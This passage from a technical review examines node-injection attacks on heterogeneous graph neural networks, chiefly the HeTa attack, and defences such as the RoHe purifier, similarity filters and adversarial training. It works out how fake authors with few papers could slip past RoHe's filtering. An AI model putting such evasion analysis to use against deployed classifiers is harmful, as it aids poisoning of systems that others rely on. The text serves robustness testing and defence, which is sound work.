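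One claim about the size of HeTa's advantage doesn't match the scores either. Wang and colleagues write that, at 1%, performance on ACM dropped by almost 35% more than under the best baseline. HAN's Macro-F1 was 39.5 points lower under HeTa than under the best baseline, and its Micro-F1 was 30.6 points lower. The 35% figure matches the 34.7 points by which HAN's Micro-F1 fell from its clean score, so they may have mixed up the two comparisons.

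### The low-degree heuristic

The most revealing comparison is in the appendix of the HeTa paper, between the full attack and its low-degree version. The table gives Micro-F1 for both at a 5% rate, with the full attack first. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Graph | HAN | HGT | SimpleHGN | RGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 0.344 / 0.416 | 0.688 / 0.617 | 0.351 / 0.563 | 0.555 / 0.498 |
| DBLP | 0.498 / 0.913 | 0.736 / 0.716 | 0.648 / 0.369 | 0.544 / 0.365 |
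| IMDB | 0.288 / 0.307 | 0.460 / 0.513 | 0.351 / 0.375 | 0.325 / 0.407 |

The low-degree version lowers scores more than the full attack in five of the twelve cases. On DBLP, SimpleHGN and RGCN score 28 and 18 points lower under it than under the full attack, while the difference for HGT is only 2 points. But it barely affects HAN, whose Micro-F1 falls from 0.929 to 0.913.

Averaged over all twelve cases, Micro-F1 is 0.482 after the full attack and 0.505 after the low-degree version. HAN on DBLP accounts for the entire difference. Without that case, the averages are 0.481 and 0.468, so the low-degree version does slightly more damage. The gradient-based selector therefore seems to make HeTa more reliable across models without making it stronger on average.

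Wang and colleagues say that the low-degree version ranks among the top two attacks overall. For HAN on DBLP, it comes third, well behind RoHe-attack's 0.777. For the other three models on DBLP, though, the strongest attack is a method that doesn't search over edges.

A tester should include both versions, because each is weaker in different cases. If a defence stopped HeTa on DBLP but not the low-degree version, testing only HeTa would give its designers false confidence. Assuming that an attacker picks the more effective version would also give a fairer estimate of the risk. Such an attacker would lower SimpleHGN's score on DBLP to 0.369 and HAN's to 0.498, although no single altered graph has been shown to do both.

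### Missing spreads and a mistaken percentage

Wang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report only the averages. They do not say whether the victims, the surrogates or the attack's random choices differed between runs. Any of these could change the result, so a reader can't tell how reliable the smaller differences are.

HGB gives some idea of how much scores normally vary. For the same four models on its version of ACM, Lv and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.8 points in clean Micro-F1 over five seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the averages of two sets of five runs would have to differ by about 1.1 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. HeTa's largest effects far exceed this. But on IMDB, the Macro-F1 scores of the two versions against HAN, 0.2465 and 0.2437, are too close to rank. At a 2% rate on ACM, SimpleHGN scored 0.1 points higher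 under FGA than on the clean graph, which is probably noise.

Variation in clean scores may also be a poor guide to variation under attack. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, a simple attack on the Squirrel graph caused an average misclassification rate of 24.9%, with a standard deviation of 33.1 points. The attack must have worked very well in some runs and hardly at all in others, which the average alone would not show.

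As in the retraining comparison, a tester should take the difference between clean and attacked scores within each seed and split, and report the average and standard deviation of these differences. The tester should also vary the attack's seed, since HeTa picks node types and starting features at random.

The Freebase result contains a small arithmetic error. Wang and colleagues describe RGCN's drop in F1 there as "a reduction of up to 60.44%". The correct calculation is

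$$\frac{0.5774 - 0.2205}{0.5774} = 0.618,$$

or 61.8%. A clean score of 0.5574 would give exactly 60.44%, so one digit of the clean score is probably wrong. The error hardly affects the conclusion, but the percentage itself needs care. It is a share of the clean score, while the drop in F1 is 35.7 points. Other percentages in the paper refer to points, and a reader who compared them directly would overrate the Freebase attack.

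It's also unclear whether this is Macro-F1 or Micro-F1, and the two can differ widely on Freebase. In HGB, RGCN scores 46.8 Macro-F1 and 58.3 Micro-F1 on it. But HGB's Freebase has 180,098 nodes and the one in HeTa's test has 43,954, so these are again different datasets with the same name.

### What careful tuning does to rankings

No one seems to have repeated HeTa's experiments with stronger baselines and tuned victim models. The best evidence of what might change comes from *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, published in May 2026, which reports more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six graphs. Each graph has only one node type, and the attacks change edges around chosen targets, so the results don't apply directly to HeTa. However, HeTa's tests share several of the weaknesses that the paper examines.

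The protocol uses five random splits, with three runs on each. For each split, the researchers tune both the victim and the attacker's surrogate on clean data, choosing the settings that perform best on the validation nodes. They then attack 50 correctly classified nodes: ten with the highest degree, ten with the lowest degree, ten with the largest margin, ten with the smallest margin, and ten chosen at random. They test the victim on each altered graph twice, once as already trained and once after retraining.

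Tuning the victim model changed the results considerably. When the SGA attack poisoned GIN, the misclassification rate differed by an average of 15 points between tuned and untuned versions. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on the Cora and Citeseer citation graphs, but some were harder to attack on PubMed. A tester who attacks an untuned model therefore can't assume that the true damage is always higher or always lower than the measured damage.

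The ranking of attacks also depended on the graph. Nettack, an early attack that changes edges and features, had an average rank of 1.64 on graphs where neighbours tend to share a class, but 5.48, second to last, on two graphs where they tend not to. FGA, one of HeTa's baselines, moved from second place to first on those two graphs. An attack that ranks first on ACM may therefore do poorly on a graph with a different structure, and a single average over three datasets can hide this.

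The study's simple baseline, L1D-RND, chooses edges using only node degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate model. Against undefended models, it was the weakest attack on graphs where neighbours share a class, but it ranked near the top on the other two graphs. Against defended models on the first group of graphs, it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion tests. These uneven results resemble those of HeTa's low-degree version and are a good reason to run simple controls on every graph and victim model.

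The study also compared test-time attacks with retraining on the altered data, a comparison that is missing for typed graphs. With one edge change per target, Nettack's average misclassification rate on the three graphs with similar neighbours rose from 27.8% before retraining to 32.5% after it, so models do not necessarily recover when they train on altered data. However, these attacks focus on a few chosen nodes and leave most of the training data clean, so retraining is unlikely to change how the model uses edges much. A global injection that affects many labelled papers could have a different effect.

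The researchers limited each experiment to 120 hours, and only three of the seven attacks finished on a citation graph with 169,343 nodes. The same protocol is practical on the three heterogeneous benchmarks because they are much smaller, and HeTa generates an attack on ACM in just over a minute. With four victim models, three graphs, five splits and three runs per split, the protocol would take 180 training runs on clean data, plus tuning. The test-time attacks and both controls don't require retraining the victims.

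## Testing defences against injected nodes

Wang and colleagues tested HeTa only on models without a defence, so its scores show what fake nodes do to an unprotected model.

The owner of a model could remove suspicious edges, limit which neighbours the attention mechanism can use, train on altered graphs, or make fake entries harder to register. Researchers have tested the first three mostly against edge changes, or on graphs with a single node type. Their results give some indication of how these defences would perform against fake nodes in heterogeneous graphs, but they cannot replace a direct test.

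### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

In many graphs, connected nodes tend to have similar features, a property called homophily. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) examined seven defences, including Jaccard-GCN. Before the model runs, Jaccard-GCN removes every edge between nodes whose Jaccard similarity is below a threshold. If the nodes are papers, this similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Two papers that each contain ten distinct words and share four have a similarity of 4/16, or 0.25. GNNGuard applies a similar filter inside the model, using the cosine similarity of the nodes' vectors.

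*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* explains why similarity filters work well against many injection attacks on ordinary graphs. An attacker who would otherwise add an edge between two existing nodes can join both to a fake node whose features have the same effect on the target. The attacker can then adjust those features to do more damage. The paper proves that, for a simplified linear model without a defence, the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best attack on existing edges. But adjusting the features also makes the fake node less and less like its target, so a similarity filter can find it.

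The advantage shrinks when the attacker keeps neighbours similar. The table compares an existing attack, TDGIA, with a version that does this. It gives the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence against each attack, and of a model that ignores edges.

| Graph | Clean | TDGIA | TDGIA, keeping neighbours similar | Model without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.4 | 57.0 | 61.8 |
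| Citeseer | 74.9 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 93.2 | 88.3 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
| Arxiv | 70.8 | 64.5 | 49.4 | 52.5 |

The filter seems to solve most of the problem under the original attack, but the owner would do better to discard the edges under the modified one. A test on a heterogeneous graph should include the same comparison, using a classifier that uses only the target nodes' own features.

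The filter is harder to apply across typed edges, because a paper's features and an author's may mean different things. The simplest solution is to compare nodes of the same type along a metapath. If the attacker injects a fake author, the target's new neighbours in HAN are all real papers, whose words the attacker cannot change. The attacker can only look for papers that use similar words to the target's but belong to different classes. If the attacker injects a fake paper, they also choose its words, so the filter should be easier to pass. But a fake paper that copied the target's words exactly would do little harm, because it would only add the target's own vector to HAN's sum.

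RGCN averages over authors directly, so the filter would have to compare an author either with the paper, after projecting both into the same space, or with the paper's other authors. Comparing the author with the paper may miss HeTa's fake nodes, because HeTa starts a fake node's features near the average for the node type it will connect to. The two ends of each fake edge therefore look similar, at least until the generator changes the features.

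### The RoHe purifier, step by step

RoHe, the defence of Zhang and colleagues, adds a filter called a purifier to the node-level attention of a metapath model. It combines feature similarity with the structure of the graph. For target $v$, neighbour $u$ and metapath $\Phi$, it works as follows:

1. Compute the transition probability $P^{\Phi}_{vu}$, the chance that a random walk from $v$ along the metapath ends at $u$. Each step divides the probability equally among the edges of the current node, so a walk through a hub gives each of the hub's neighbours very little.
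2. Compute the feature similarity $e^{\Phi}_{vu} = h_v \cdot h_u$, the dot product of the two projected feature vectors.
3. Multiply them to get a confidence score, $s^{\Phi}_{vu} = \sigma(P^{\Phi}_{vu}\, e^{\Phi}_{vu})$.
4. Keep the $T$ neighbours with the highest scores. Set the mask $m^{\Phi}_{vu}$ to 0 for these and to $-\infty$ for all others.
5. Apply softmax to $e^{\Phi}_{vu} + m^{\Phi}_{vu}$. Every masked neighbour gets a weight of exactly zero.

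In the toy graph with the hub, p1 shares one author with p2, another with p3, and the added author a3 with 63 unrelated papers. The walk reaches p2 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and each unrelated paper with probability 1/3 × 1/64 = 1/192. Suppose the dot products are 4 for p1 with itself, 2 for p2 and p3, and 1 for each unrelated paper. Ordinary softmax would give the 63 unrelated papers 71% of the total weight. With $T = 3$, the purifier keeps only p1, p2 and p3, with weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

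The transition probability affects only which neighbours are kept. The final attention weights depend on features alone, so if a misleading neighbour passes the filter, its transition probability does not reduce its weight.

### What RoHe achieved against added edges

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested RoHe on 500 target nodes per graph. The attacker added paper-author edges to ACM and DBLP, and paper-reference edges to Aminer, another academic graph. The table gives Micro-F1.

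| Graph | Model | Clean | 1 added edge | 3 added edges | 5 added edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | HAN | 0.926 | 0.528 | 0.330 | 0.240 |
| ACM | HAN with RoHe | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.902 | 0.882 |
| ACM | HAN with Jaccard filter | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.860 | 0.848 |
| DBLP | HAN | 0.942 | 0.332 | 0.096 | 0.060 |
| DBLP | HAN with RoHe | 0.942 | 0.936 | 0.864 | 0.808 |
| DBLP | HAN with Jaccard filter | 0.934 | 0.816 | 0.812 | 0.802 |
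| Aminer | HAN | 0.882 | 0.346 | 0.134 | 0.102 |
| Aminer | HAN with RoHe | 0.838 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.802 |

RoHe prevented most of the damage on all three graphs. The much simpler Jaccard filter came close on DBLP, where the two defences differed by 0.6 points with five added edges, or three of the 500 target nodes. RoHe's clearest advantage is on Aminer, where nodes have only one-hot vectors, so no two nodes share a feature for the Jaccard filter to compare. RoHe can still compare the vectors the model learns.

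The purifier's transition probability and mask both contributed. With only the transition probability, HAN scored 0.900 on ACM after one added edge but 0.304 after five. With only the mask, it scored 0.780 after one edge.

The defence was less effective on other models. On DBLP with five added edges, RoHe raised MAGNN's score from 0.416 to 0.682. The full purifier needed too much memory on GTN, which scored 0.172 with the transition probability alone, compared with 0.128 undefended. Three of HeTa's four victim models, RGCN, HGT and SimpleHGN, do not aggregate over metapath neighbours, so protecting them would require a different design.

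### Why fake authors may get past the purifier

The edge attacks tended to link targets to hubs, a pattern the transition probability penalises. A fake author limited to five edges is not a hub. Zhang and colleagues did not test this case, but their formula gives the transition probabilities. A genuine co-authored paper such as p2 has a probability of 1/6 in every row of the table.

| Misleading neighbour of p1 | Its transition probability | How many times higher p2's is |
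|---|---|---|
| Paper reached through a hub with 64 papers | 1/192 | 32 |
| Paper reached through a fake author with 5 papers | 1/15 | 2.5 |
| Paper reached through a fake author with 2 papers | 1/6 | 1 |
| Fake paper that lists both a1 and a2 (without a3) | 1/3 | 0.5 |

If p2's dot product with p1 is 2, a paper reached through the hub needs a dot product with p1 above 64 to outrank p2, while one reached through the five-paper author needs only a value above 5. The ranking therefore depends much more on the features when the path goes through the five-paper author. For the fake paper, the transition probability even favours the attacker, who also chooses that paper's features.

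A genuine co-author can also have more papers than the fake one. If a1 had ten papers, the transition probability from p1 to each would be 1/30, half that of a paper reached through the fake author.

The fixed number $T$ is another weakness. A target with no more than $T$ neighbours keeps all of them, whatever their scores. The wireless communication paper in Zhang and colleagues' ACM example had six PAP neighbours. A fake author linked to that paper and to four unrelated ones would raise the count to ten, and a purifier with $T = 10$ would remove none of them. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 5 to 50 for one metapath on DBLP, and found that small values discarded useful neighbours while large values kept harmful ones.

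Dot products can also be negative, and multiplying a negative number by a small probability brings it closer to zero. Among neighbours with negative similarity, the purifier therefore ranks those reached through a hub above equally dissimilar ones reached through a less prolific author. This matters only when fewer than $T$ neighbours have positive scores, which could easily happen for a low-degree target.

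By these calculations, RoHe should remove a smaller share of misleading neighbours when they come from fake authors with few papers than when they come from hubs. This does not mean the total damage will be larger, since an author with two papers gives each paper only one new neighbour. A tester can check the prediction by injecting authors with 2, 5 and 20 papers, recording what share of the new neighbours remains after masking, and comparing Micro-F1 with and without RoHe. Fake papers need to be tested in a separate run.

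### Training on altered graphs

Robust training, often called adversarial training, exposes the model to attacks while it learns. For injected nodes, the owner could add a fresh set of fake authors or papers at each training step and train the model to classify the real papers correctly despite them. This would push the model away from relying too heavily on any one neighbour. Because the injections vary, the model is less likely to adapt to just one set of fake nodes than it is with ordinary retraining on a poisoned graph.

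*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* reports encouraging results on ordinary graphs. The strongest group of defences added adversarial training and layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector. Under the version of TDGIA that keeps neighbours similar, the best of them scored 79.5 on Cora and 63.6 on Arxiv, compared with 57.0 and 49.4 for the best similarity-based defence. The protection was weaker when the attacker targeted chosen nodes. In that setting, another attack reduced the score of the group's best defence on Arxiv from 72.1 to 39.5, well below the 52.5 of the model without edges.

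*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), a paper on backdoor defences, notes that robust training often needs many altered graphs, which take a lot of computation to generate, and that it can lower accuracy on clean graphs. In a heterogeneous graph, the model's owner also has to decide which node types and relations to attack during training. A model trained only against fake authors may still be vulnerable to fake papers. A fair test should therefore include attacks that use a node type or relation left out of the training attacks.

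### Other defences for heterogeneous graphs

RoHe has few direct successors. HeteroGuard, another defence for HGNNs, dates from the same year and was accepted at a workshop on machine learning on graphs. Some newer work addresses models trained without labels. One way to train them is contrastive learning, in which a model learns to give similar vectors to different views of the same node and different vectors to different nodes. *Unsupervised Heterogeneous Graph Rewriting Attack via Node Clustering* (2024) showed that an attacker does not need labels either to damage such models, and can use clusters of nodes in place of classes.

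Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heterogeneous Graph Contrastive Learning Robustness via Hierarchical Vulnerability Protection*, propose HVP-HGCL, a defence for contrastive models on heterogeneous graphs. They argue that earlier defences prune the neighbourhoods of all nodes equally and so remove structure that a model trained without labels needs. HVP-HGCL first identifies the nodes most sensitive to an attack, then protects them at each layer, because the effects of an attack build up from one layer to the next. They report better robustness and competitive accuracy.

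Protecting selected nodes is well suited to defending against injected nodes, since targets with few neighbours are often the easiest to attack. But an attacker who can estimate which nodes are protected could target the others. A test should therefore let the attacker choose targets after the defence is set up, and report the damage to protected and unprotected nodes separately.

Other recent work has different aims. *Robust Heterogeneous Graph Classification for Molecular Property Prediction with Information Bottleneck* protects models that classify whole molecules, where nobody registers new nodes in a shared graph. *Towards Robust Heterogeneous Graph Explanations under Structural Perturbations*, by Lu, Jiao and colleagues, studies how to explain a model's predictions when the graph contains structural noise. Such explanations could help an owner investigate a suspicious prediction, but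 they do not protect the classifier.

### Checks at registration

An owner can also try to keep fake nodes out of the graph. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* notes that database administrators could remove conspicuous ones. Other checks would apply when someone creates an entry:

- Identity checks tie an account to a verified person or institution, which limits how many fake authors one attacker can create.
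- Costs, such as a fee or a waiting period, grow with the number of fake nodes. Hou and colleagues' attack needed a median of 298 fake apps to hide one malicious app, so a fee of $10 per app would add nearly $3,000.
- Provenance records show who added each edge and whether the other party agreed. If every listed author had to confirm a paper, a fake paper could not link to real authors without their cooperation.

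A tester can represent these checks as tighter limits on the attack. Identity checks and fees reduce the number of fake nodes, and confirmation reduces the number of real nodes that fake nodes can link to. For example, the tester could allow fake nodes to link only to a random 10% of authors, to represent people who confirm requests carelessly, and then generate the attack again under that limit.

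HeTa's results give a rough idea of how strict the checks would need to be. If they caught 80% of the fake nodes at a 5% injection rate on ACM, about 109 of 547 would remain, the same number as at a 1% rate. At 1%, HAN's Micro-F1 was only 0.558, compared with 0.905 on the clean graph. This estimate is uncertain because the attacker would not have optimised the remaining nodes as a set, although those that passed the checks might also be the most convincing. Checks also delay or reject some real newcomers, and the tester can estimate the effect of this by removing a share of real nodes from the clean graph.

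### Attacks designed with the defence in mind

A defence may score well only because the attacker did not know about it. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested for this on two citation graphs with a single node type. They chose seven of 49 published defences to cover the main approaches, and designed adaptive attacks for each, meaning attacks that use full knowledge of the model and its defence. These attacks lowered the measured robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks designed for an undefended model. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network.

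The first successful attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour of work. Many defences look for one property that separates fake edges from real ones, and an attacker who knows the property can avoid edges that have it. *GPromptShield* (2026) makes the same criticism and describes a detector trained on many generated fake edges, instead of choosing the property by hand. Newer injection attacks, such as the one by Zhang, Pei and colleagues, are already designed to make fake nodes blend in.

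In RoHe's own results on ACM, MAGNN with RoHe scored 0.901 after one added edge and 0.909 after five. An attacker allowed five edges can stop at one, so a good attack should never do less damage with a larger budget. The search probably missed harmful edges, so these results don't show that none existed. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the strongest attack found at or below each budget.

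The purifier's mask may be partly responsible. A masked neighbour has a weight of exactly zero, so a small change to its edge does not affect the prediction and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows gradients through the mask therefore gets no information about that edge. BUPT-GAMMA's *RoHe* code has separate notebooks for attacking HAN and HAN with RoHe, but an attack on a defended model is not adaptive if the mask blocks the gradients its search relies on. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend replacing such hard filters with smooth approximations during the search, then restoring the complete defence to measure the final score.

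For a typed graph, a tester could run four attacks against each defended model: random injection, the low-degree control, HeTa's altered graph, and an injection attack optimised against the defence. The first three are quick and can expose a weak defence. In one set of tests in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, a simple method based on degrees and features made the defended model GRAND misclassify 8% to 11% of targets on the Squirrel graph, while four more elaborate attacks never exceeded 5.3%. The results varied by about 10 points between runs, but they show why a defence that stops HeTa should also be tested against the controls.

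Passing the three quick tests is not enough. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that SVD-GCN, a defence that simplifies the adjacency matrix, would partly pass a test made up of attacks designed for other models. An attack designed for SVD-GCN reduced its accuracy on one graph to below 24% by changing 2% of the edges. Withstanding adaptive attacks does not prove a defence safe either, since a better attack may exist. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) points out that most graph defences are heuristics aimed at particular attacks and come with no guarantees.

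### What a defence costs on a clean graph

A defence can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. RoHe lowered HAN's clean Micro-F1 by 0.6 points on ACM and 4.4 points on Aminer, but did not lower it on DBLP. It lowered MAGNN's by 1.0 point on ACM and 2.2 points on DBLP. Chen and colleagues found in their backdoor tests that pruning can also lower clean accuracy.

Improving robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. Among the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested, those with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust. But they didn't test robust training, which *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* says can reduce accuracy.

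Whether RoHe's protection justifies its loss of clean accuracy depends on how common attacks are. On Aminer, RoHe loses 4.4 points on clean predictions and gains 49.4 points on predictions under a one-edge attack, so it improves average accuracy only if attackers target more than about 8% of the nodes. On DBLP, the clean score did not change, so any attack at all would justify using RoHe. An owner who cares more about a few important predictions than about the average might accept the loss on Aminer even if attacks were rarer. The 8% threshold is based on RoHe's gain against one particular attack, and it would rise if an adaptive attack reduced that gain.
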